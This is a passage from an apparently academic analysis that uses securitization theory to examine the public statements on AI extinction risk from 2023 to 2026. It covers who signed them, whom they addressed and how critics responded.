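The 22-word extinction statement includes no date, no call for immediate action and no instruction to anyone. Its signatories said that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", which is a request for attention and money. They placed that priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, whereas in the Copenhagen School's pattern the speaker puts the threat above everything else.

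Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, left policy measures out of the extinction statement on purpose. He told the *New York Times* that the Center did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because such a menu "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The short form was meant to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular risks or the steps to take. Hendrycks told *Fortune* that he hoped the sentence would inspire more thought about policies (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

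Meyer suspected that the missing detail suited the heads of AI companies, who could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and then signed the extinction statement, which did not mention a pause. The suspicion is reasonable, but Altman did discuss measures elsewhere. Roose reports that he supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models, and that a week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He could accept these measures, and neither would have stopped OpenAI's work that summer.

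### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who have made the most careful attempt to sort texts of this kind, classify the extinction statement as a strong securitizing move. They collected 25 texts, each of which came through an established institutional channel and from somebody with the authority or influence to shape public debate. They took the press articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. To reduce the chance of finding only what they expected, they included texts that were nuanced about the dangers or contradicted one another.

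They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after one round of reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and the researchers went back to the passages to interpret the numbers. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, while "risk" had 1,135 and "threat" only 383. Passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" seven times, so American talk of regulating AI mostly goes together with talk of risk.

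To interpret these patterns, they adapted a framework that Mark Rhinard and colleagues had used to study climate adaptation. It distinguishes three ways of presenting an issue.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued, threatening its existence | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can govern, measure and adjust |
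| What the speaker wants done | Defend against an external threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit by weighing the issue against other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's results show the sharpest contrast between two official documents, President Biden's Executive Order on AI of October 2023 and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress and the president set up. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. The order's most frequent code was "risk", at 42.24%. The commission's report referred to China 696 times, and "adversary" made up 5.5% of its codings.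 Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as risk-based and the report as threat-based.

The researchers say it isn't surprising that a national security commission wrote about adversaries, because a body's mandate shapes how it talks. Most of the threat-based government documents dated from Donald Trump's first term, but the researchers had too few texts to separate the effect of the administration from that of the institution. Two of the 25 texts contained no security language of either kind. One was a 2024 State Department statement that mentioned no enemy, no threat and nothing in need of protection.

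The extinction statement is a single sentence, too short for percentages of code density to be meaningful, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified it by reading it. They call it threat-based macrosecuritization because the signatories present AI as an existential threat to humanity, call for urgent action beyond conventional risk management, and list AI with dangers, such as nuclear war, to which governments have historically responded in exceptional ways.

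The extinction statement supports the first of these reasons, but the second is hard to find in it. The researchers identify threat-based language by explicit talk of threats and urgent calls for action, and risk-based language by the vocabulary of risk and references to more traditional regulation. The statement uses "risk" and "risks" once each and does not use "threat". It opens with "mitigating", a word that insurers and engineers use for reducing a danger they do not expect to remove. It includes no specific action, and therefore none that goes beyond conventional risk management.

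The comparison with nuclear war is their best evidence, but it can also be used against them. Governments have prepared for nuclear war with secrecy and vast arsenals, and have also used treaties and inspections to limit the danger. They have imposed lockdowns during pandemics, but they also run vaccination programmes and disease surveillance every year, even when there is no emergency. The phrase "pandemics and nuclear war" could therefore suggest either emergency measures, like the lockdown in Johnson's broadcast, or routine work, like that of a committee of epidemiologists.

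The classification looks stranger when compared with another in the same study. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also examined statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, and classed the group's Beijing statement of March 2024 as risk-based. That statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and called for technical research and "a prudent international governance regime". It received the milder label even though it gave a time frame and the Center for AI Safety's statement did not. The reason seems to be that the scientists described a moderate remedy, while the Center specified none.

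### Riskification

The idea that risk and threat call for different politics comes largely from Olaf Corry, who later co-wrote the reply to Nathan Sears. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that speaking of risk is a different speech act from speaking of threats, and called it riskification. A threat is a direct cause of harm, and the response is to defend against it. Risk politics deals with the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is long-term, precautionary management. For example, fighting a fire that is moving towards a village is a response to a threat, while clearing dry undergrowth around the village every spring is a way of managing risk.

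Corry insisted that risk politics is separate from securitization and comes "with its own advantages and dangers". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use his distinction but treat risk-based talk as a form of securitization. If the extinction statement's language is risk-based, it is therefore a mild securitizing move on their terms and possibly not a securitizing move on Corry's.

The sentence fits his account of risk well. AI in 2023 was not killing people in the way the coronavirus was in 2020. The signatories worried about what later systems might make possible, which is a condition for harm and not yet a cause of it. They asked the world to reduce the danger and named no enemy. The size of the stake does not fit, however. Most risk politics deals with harms that a society could absorb and learn from, such as floods or defective medicines. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so even a small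 probability of one has some of the force of a threat.

Climate campaigners have combined apocalyptic stakes with the language of management for decades. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of global climate debates, found that speakers often use apocalyptic images, but that these images mostly advance risk management and rarely lead to exceptional measures. It also suggests that day-to-day risk management depends on the frightening claims for its legitimacy. Hendrycks could have accepted that as a description of his aim, since he wanted one alarming sentence that would start people thinking about policies.

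The extinction statement is best described as an existential claim in a risk-based framing. Of the three parts of a securitizing move, it contains the claim of an existential threat, only a faint claim of urgency, and no call for emergency measures. Listeners could complete the move by demanding emergency action, or they could treat the threat as a risk to be managed and set up a safety agency.

### The precedents for a pause

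The Future of Life Institute told readers that society had paused dangerous technologies before and could do so again. The pause proposed in its letter was an emergency measure if the earlier ones were, but it looks much less extraordinary if scientists and regulators managed those in the normal way.

The Future of Life Institute's main example, given in the FAQs and not in the letter, is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The Institute says that scientists halted experiments because of possible hazards, and that leading researchers and government experts then met, prohibited some experiments and designed rules for the rest. It adds that biotechnology made huge progress afterwards. The Institute had already held its own AI conference at Asilomar in 2017, and it cites the resulting Asilomar AI Principles near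 the start of the pause letter.

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health wrote guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Nobody declared an emergency or suspended a law. The scientists who made the request would themselves give something up, which probably helped it succeed.

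The four other examples, from the Future of Life Institute's footnote to the pause letter, are less alike than they appear in the list. Human cloning became illegal in many countries after the birth of Dolly the sheep, mostly through ordinary legislation. The nearest thing to an emergency was in Britain in 2001, but even there ministers put a bill through Parliament, which banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks after a court ruling exposed a gap in the law.

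Some countries relied on law to prevent human germline modification, which means changing genes in a way that children inherit. Scientists elsewhere relied on a shared understanding that nobody should try it yet. Almost everybody held back, but one researcher was enough to break this self-restraint. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced that he had tried it and that twin girls had been born. A court in China later sent him to prison.

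The closest parallel to a government moratorium on AI is the US pause in funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In October 2014 the government stopped funding such work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, with no fixed end date. It resumed funding in December 2017, once it had a new review process. It needed no special powers for the pause because it was paying for the research.

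Eugenics does not belong on the list of technologies that society sensibly paused. Governments in several countries practised it through compulsory sterilisation, citing a supposed danger to the nation's health. It is a better example of what can go wrong when a government claims to protect a population.

None of the actual research pauses was emergency politics, which supports a modest reading of the Future of Life Institute's demand. But in each case that worked smoothly, someone had leverage over the researchers, usually because they shared a profession or a funder. The AI labs of 2023 were companies spending private money in competition with one another. The Institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to go on. A government that wanted the same restraint from them would have had to compel them, and Asilomar is not a useful comparison for compulsion.

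### Two stronger demands

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed it. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about superhuman AI for two decades. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that if anybody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

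Yudkowsky's argument for urgency includes a point of no return, which the pause letter lacks. Engineers normally improve a technology by learning from its failures. He argued that the first serious failure of an AI much cleverer than its makers would kill everyone who might have learned from it, so its makers would have to succeed on the first critical attempt. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought solving safety could reasonably take at least half that time. He also expected no warning, since a lab might cross the critical line without noticing.

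Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, track every such chip sold and set a ceiling on the computing power used for training, then lower it as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a large training run, and should tell the world that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's statement placed AI alongside nuclear war, not above it.

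Few texts come closer to the Copenhagen School's definition of a securitizing move. In notes published two days later, Yudkowsky agreed with critics that an alliance that threatened to strike a non-signatory would be doing something "extraordinary", which is the theory's own word, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished reactor in Iraq as a precedent. He denied having proposed the first use of nuclear weapons and said he meant that the allies should not back down if the other side threatened to use them. He also said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

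The Future of Life Institute moved partway towards his position in 2025 with a new statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its introductory paragraph mentions that leading companies aim to build such systems within a decade, and lists dangers from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and possible extinction. The statement had attracted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō.

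The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that its own 2023 statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, that the pause letter called for a specific policy over a clear period, and that the 2025 text did something of both. Critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, objected that the signatories had not explained how anyone would carry out a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander and others defended statements of consensus as a way to get people to work out the details. Hendrycks had made the same argument in 2023.

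The 2025 statement asks for a prohibition, which is a stronger measure than a pause. Under the pause letter, a lab could have waited six months and argued that it had done what the Institute asked. The prohibition would instead last until scientists and the public agreed to lift it, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. The statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public buy-in or who would decide.

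Stuart Russell, who supported both texts, played the demand down. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Drug regulation is the obvious model. Companies may not sell a medicine until they have shown that it is safe, and this rule is not considered an emergency measure. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies may develop and test a medicine before approval, whereas the signatories want to prohibit development itself. Drug approval also does not require public support, which the signatories demand.

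The demand for public consent is the statement's most interesting feature for securitization theory. A securitizing actor usually asks the audience to end debate so that somebody can act, but the signatories want companies to stop until the public has finished debating. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* likewise criticizes companies for pursuing dangerous technology without guardrails, oversight or "broad public consent". The measure is drastic, but it could be lifted through ordinary politics.

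| Text | Threat | Urgency | Measure | When it would end | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilization, and lesser harms | "Immediately", with no point of no return | Labs pause for at least six months; otherwise governments impose a moratorium; also audits, liability and regulators | After six months or more, once systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | A restrained securitizing move with a mostly ordinary programme |
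| Yudkowsky's article (March 2023) | Death of everyone on Earth | No second attempt after a failure | Worldwide shutdown of large training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | No end date | A complete threat-based securitizing move |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Extinction | Implied only by "priority" | None | Not applicable | An existential claim in a risk-based framing |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Extinction and loss of freedom, control and work, all in the introduction | "The coming decade", in the introduction | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | On scientific consensus and public buy-in | A securitizing move that ordinary politics can end |

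### Whether the danger would justify emergency powers

Wæver's preference for "less security, more politics" weighs against emergency claims in general. Hobson and Corry stress his worry about the effect of "us-and-them" thinking on the politics of subjects such as poverty and the environment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly recommend that governments manage AI's dangers first as risks and eventually as ordinary policy, which they think would make international agreement easier.

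Wæver's advice counts less against the pause letter than it seems to, because he was thinking of issues that already had a normal politics which a security claim might displace. In March 2023 few countries had any law on advanced AI, and most of the measures on the Institute's list, such as regulators, audits and liability rules, would have created such law.

Alarming claims have not always had the effects Wæver feared. Oels (2012) describes the Copenhagen School's concern that securitizing climate change could legitimise a state of exception, in which governments impose drastic measures undemocratically, but researchers found no evidence that this had happened. Framing AI as a risk has its own dangers, however, because precaution has no obvious limit, as Hobson and Corry objected.

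In May 2023, Meyer dismissed the extinction statement, writing that it would probably feed a "moral panic" about AI. The criminologist Ian Loader, writing in the same symposium as the security scholar Rita Floyd, argues that criticism of this kind usually assumes what it needs to show. Calling a reaction a panic means saying it is out of proportion, and nobody can know that without some view of how large the danger is.

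Floyd has tried to give people a better basis for judging. The theory that Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarises borrows from the just war tradition, the long line of thought about when a war is morally permissible. It sets five conditions for starting a securitization:

- There is a real existential threat, with a sufficiently high probability.
- The thing to be protected serves basic human needs. Human beings qualify automatically.
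- The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- Securitization has a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Three further conditions apply to the measures themselves, which must be aimed only at the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights.

These conditions are meant for measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in ordinary times. A voluntary six-month halt to a few training runs hardly needs such justification, but airstrikes on a foreign data centre do, and a government moratorium falls somewhere in between.

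Whether the threat is real enough to justify emergency measures depends on its probability, about which experts openly disagreed. If the probability is high enough, a short pause easily passes the test of proportion because it would do little harm, but it has a poor chance of averting extinction by itself. The Institute admitted that the real work would take longer than the pause, and Yudkowsky wrote that six months would not close the gap. His own plan, which included airstrikes, might work if governments enforced it. But it accepts a risk of nuclear war on behalf of the same humanity it is supposed to save, so it is proportionate only if extinction is almost as certain as he believed. He also expected governments to reject the plan, which makes it less likely to succeed.

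Meeting all five conditions makes a securitization permissible but not obligatory. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only when governments have tried less harmful measures at least once and those have failed. Trying them gives better evidence of whether they work than guessing does, and it may reduce the problem. By that standard, nobody had a duty to impose an emergency moratorium in 2023, because governments had barely begun to try anything else.

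She allows an exception when trying other measures first would take too long. A government under attack by ballistic missiles need not attempt diplomacy first. Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI is a similar case because the first failure would also be the last. The comparison is weak because radar shows a missile in flight, while in 2023 the evidence for an uncontrollable AI consisted mainly of arguments about systems that did not yet exist. People who found those arguments compelling saw no reason to wait for direct evidence. Others thought that weaker AI systems would provide some warning and that regulators could learn from them.

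Floyd also requires emergency measures to end once the threat has gone. The scientific consensus required by the Statement on Superintelligence is a similar condition, since agreement that the technology is safe would mean that the danger had passed. The 2025 signatories also ask for public buy-in, which has no counterpart among Floyd's conditions. Loader found it surprising that she had left out the consent of the audience.

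Most of these tests can't be applied to the extinction statement because it proposes no measure whose harm could be weighed against its good, or whose chance of success could be compared with that of the alternatives. The signatories may have felt that this made the statement safe to sign. It also meant that anyone who later wanted special powers over AI could cite hundreds of experts to support the claim of danger, and choose the remedy alone.

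## Who spoke and whom they addressed

If listeners are left to choose the remedy for a danger, it matters who they are. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter addressed AI companies and mentioned governments as a fallback, while the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement addressed nobody in particular. People often wrongly summarise both texts as appeals by scientists to the world's governments.

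### The addressees

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote "we call on all AI labs" twice, at the top and again when it set out its demand. But the Institute explained in its FAQs that the call "addresses a very small pool of actors", the few able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4. Governments appear only in the fallback, a single conditional sentence that names none of them. Even the list of regulators, audits and liability rules is a request to industry, because the Institute wrote that AI developers "must work with policymakers" to create them.

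The Institute asked the labs to act first, which is in tension with its warning that such decisions must not rest with "unelected tech leaders". It hoped that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them. If that pressure was what kept the labs from pausing, their leaders needed a way to trust one another more than they needed persuading, and an open letter could not provide one.

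The extinction statement has no addressee. It does not say who should make reducing the risk "a global priority", and neither of the aims in the Center for AI Safety's preamble, open discussion and common knowledge, requires any particular body to act. In its online forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center added that it hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of views that people can voice publicly without seeming eccentric, and to focus "public and international attention". The Center mentioned governments only in its press release, where Dan Hendrycks said that "the AI industry and governments around the world" needed to confront the risk.

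### Whose acceptance counts

The Copenhagen School said that a securitizing move needs an audience, but not how to identify it. In 2005 the political scientist Thierry Balzacq pointed to a deeper problem, which Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert discuss in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, a 2022 review for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. Some speech acts take effect whether or not listeners accept them, as when an official names a ship. Balzacq argued that securitization cannot be an act of this kind and also depend on an audience's acceptance. He treated it as persuasion, which works only if listeners are convinced, so a speaker has to fit the claim to what those particular listeners already know and feel.

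Balzacq also distinguished two kinds of support that a speaker needs. Moral support is the feeling, usually among the public, that the speaker is right about the threat. Formal support comes from the body that can authorise the measures. In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, Roe (2008) applied the distinction to the British government's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He found that the public could offer moral support on whether Iraq was a security issue, but that parliament's formal support for the extraordinary measures mattered more. He therefore divides securitization into an identification stage, when people agree that there is a threat, and a mobilization stage, when somebody authorises a response.

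The Center for AI Safety stopped at identification, since it asked nobody to authorize anything. The Future of Life Institute also sought mobilization, but its choice of addressee gave the voluntary pause an unusual formal audience. The people who could order a training run to stop in March 2023 were a few chief executives, who answered to boards and investors rather than to an electorate, as members of parliament do when they vote for a war.

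The executives may not have been able to authorise a joint pause. Each company was free to stop its own work, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but it shows the legal risk of doing what the Institute asked without a government's involvement.

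Mark Salter, another theorist whose work Wertman and Kaunert review, distinguishes four settings for a securitizing move: elite, technocratic, scientific and popular. Each has its own rules about what counts as a good argument, and success in one may not carry over to another. His example is Total Information Awareness, an American surveillance programme that the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported but the Senate rejected in 2003. The extinction statement was best suited to the scientific setting, where a colleague's signature counts for a lot. The Institute's letter demanded action from an elite in a form designed for the public, and an executive could ignore it without answering the argument.

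Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, compared 32 empirical studies and concluded that theorists had portrayed the audience as too passive. In most versions of the theory, the audience can only accept or reject what the speaker proposes, but in the cases Côté examined, audiences helped define the threat and choose the policy. A later article based on 32 such studies, *Agents without agency*, takes its title from this criticism.

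Within days of the pause letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, according to the Future of Life Institute. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter. The Institute had asked companies to stop training and had not mentioned the commission, so one of its supporters had changed both the measure and the addressee.

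Rita Floyd would leave the audience out of the analysis. She has called it "a normative concept in analytical disguise", meaning that it reflects how Wæver thought politics ought to work rather than how it does. Floyd looks instead at whether action follows the warning. Organisations with no power to act can hardly meet that test, but it is useful for judging the company heads who signed the extinction statement. If an executive warns of extinction and the company then trains its next model on schedule, an audience's approval does not seem to add much to the case that the warning was a securitization.

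### Borrowed authority

The two non-profits lacked a minister's standing with the public, and few people outside the field had heard of them. They relied on their signatories for what Wertman and Kaunert call "epistemic authority", the standing of someone in a position to know. The pause letter's list of signatories begins with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the Institute describes as co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The Center's press release emphasizes credentials even more. It mentions signatories who wrote standard textbooks on three branches of the subject, the scientists behind every version of GPT, and the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

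Scientists who warn about their own field are persuasive partly because listeners expect people to defend their life's work. Hinton had a stronger claim to this credibility than most, because he had left Google earlier in 2023 to speak freely about possible harms (Los Angeles Times, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology*, 2023). But somebody who understands how a neural network learns does not necessarily know how governments, armies and markets will use it, or how systems that nobody has built will behave. AI researchers had more authority on whether the technology was advancing quickly and whether its makers understood it than on whether it could cause extinction.

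The Center also recruited experts on the dangers to which it compared AI, including Angela Kane, formerly the United Nations' high representative for disarmament, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter. They could speak with authority about nuclear war, but not about whether AI posed a comparable risk.

The signatories' nationalities matter as well as their expertise, because the claim is made on behalf of humanity. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the extinction statement's signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lead drafter of a set of AI principles issued in Beijing, signed both texts. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute signed the extinction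 statement. Their names made it harder to dismiss the danger as an American preoccupation, much as Frédéric Joliot-Curie's had helped the 1955 manifesto appeal to both sides in the Cold War. However, they signed as academics and could not commit their government. No head of a Chinese AI company is among the most prominent signatories that the Center displays.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

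The Institute's authority depended on experts who, as it admitted, did not all agree with it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined how far they disagreed in *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for a university course. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All read and approved the paper's presentation of their views.

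Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong measure. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he had weighed it up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

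The signatories wanted attention, though not always from the labs. Some had the developers in mind. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since an executive who slowed down could point to it. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers stop them. Others were thinking of regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy even if the moratorium failed, as long as the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation.

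This makes the common summary partly right. The Institute addressed companies, but some signatories were really addressing governments and the public instead.

It is more awkward for the Institute that a large majority of the signatories interviewed did not envision "the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. They worried about convincing falsehoods, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. They also worried about the release of products that their makers did not understand, which several considered bad engineering. Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, compared it to a civil engineer building a new kind of bridge and letting the public try it.

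The sample is small and, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, biased, though the direction of the bias is unclear. The Institute had personally invited the early signatories, which should have favoured people who shared its concerns, but those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. Still, if these 37 were at all typical, many of the experts who gave the letter its authority did not accept its claim about survival, the one claim that made it a securitizing move, and used the letter for their own purposes, as Côté's active audiences do. Signatories of the extinction statement had less freedom to do this, because its only claim was about extinction.

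### The heads of the AI companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which asked nothing of them, but not the pause letter, which asked them to suspend their most important work. Three DeepMind researchers did sign the letter, including Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as did Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who later signed the statement too.

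Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, many of whom had expressed such concerns privately. This fits his aim of creating common knowledge. The executives could already reach officials without an open statement. According to ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, an Australian news report, Altman and Hassabis had met President Biden and Vice-President Harris at the White House that month, and Altman had testified to Congress. By signing publicly, they could add an admission that outsiders would not expect from people selling the technology.

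The Copenhagen School uses the term "functional actor" for an organisation that strongly affects a field of security but is neither the thing protected nor the one raising the alarm. Its example was a polluting company. AI companies had a similar position, but in May 2023 the heads of such companies signed the extinction statement, raising the alarm about their own product.

Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center noted in its press release. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not join them in signing. The trade publication CIO Dive noted that nobody had signed from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Meta and Hugging Face favoured releasing models openly, and strict licensing of powerful models could have hurt them. Self-interest can therefore explain a decision not to sign as easily as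 a decision to sign.

Critics saw self-interest in the signatures. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, because customers would think a technology that might end the world must be worth buying. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami and asked why companies kept releasing and improving something they feared so much.

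Goudarzi's question is the best of these. Competition between the labs, which the Institute blamed, explains the behaviour but does not excuse it. The marketing charge does not explain why many people with nothing to sell signed, or why Hinton gave up a senior post. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He therefore did not invent the fear to advertise ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later.

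The charge of regulatory capture concerns what happens after the warning. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the commentator Erick Erickson explains that a company that cannot get rid of a law takes control of the people who enforce it. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. In 2023 critics used the idea more loosely, arguing that a frightened government turns for advice to the companies that understand the technology, and that those companies recommend licences and audits that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, whom the Los Angeles Times cites, called the Center's funding opaque and speculated about a link between its campaign and the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for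 regulation and then gained a say in it.

This theory fits the pause letter poorly, because the letter asked the leading companies to stop, which would have helped their rivals. One of its best-known signatories, Elon Musk, was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. The theory fits the extinction statement better, since its signatories included the executives who stood to gain. The Center replied by endorsing a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harms ranging from copyright infringement to chemical weapons. Liability would fall heavily on the largest developers, so the Center was evidently not just doing their bidding. Its endorsement did not bind Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who had signed only the one-sentence statement.

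Critics still accused executives of self-interest after the executives asked for a slowdown. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. If critics see self-interest both when executives ask for nothing and when they ask for a slowdown, no request can prove them wrong. The disadvantages a company accepts are better evidence of its motives. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever other companies did, and Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too.

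### An appeal to one government

Two months before that essay, Amodei and other AI company staff had signed a public statement addressed to a much narrower audience than either 2023 text. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees, asks only that the United States government back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI development becomes automated. The signatories feared that AI would soon do much of AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anybody could understand or control. They added that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone.

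The AI staff who signed the 2026 text did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) made this clear on the day of publication, when slightly fewer people had signed, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the text. Others missed the distinction, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. As in 2023, the retelling made a careful request simpler and more dramatic.

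The employees appealed directly to a body that could give what Roe calls formal support. The Center for AI Safety had avoided doing this, and the Future of Life Institute had done it only conditionally. The employees' request was also modest enough for that body to grant by ordinary means, such as funding research and opening talks with other countries. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had signed the extinction statement, said the employees' statement helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

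The 2026 appeal, addressed to Washington, was somewhat narrower than the 2023 texts. The companies that Stan lists, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are all American, and a Chinese scientist would have had little reason to petition the US government. Christian Ryan, a signatory at Anthropic, wrote that as a foreign national he saw an American-backed effort as "existential", both for the liberties of the free world and for the prosperity of all. The signatories were also less independent than in 2023. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors and the 2026 appeal as vice-presidents at Meta and Google respectively. Meta, the most conspicuous absence in 2023, was now represented by signatories including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

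The signatories brought more knowledge of the most advanced systems, but may have had less standing with the government they were addressing. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability". By then, the thousand or so employees further down the list may have helped the appeal more than the executives at the top.

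## How the public and other experts responded

The two non-profits could win over the public most easily, since citizens give up nothing by offering moral support. American pollsters soon found that majorities supported both texts but that few people worried much about AI. Other experts were harder to win over. Some rejected the talk of extinction, and at least one who feared it as much as any signatory came to think that the pause letter had done harm.

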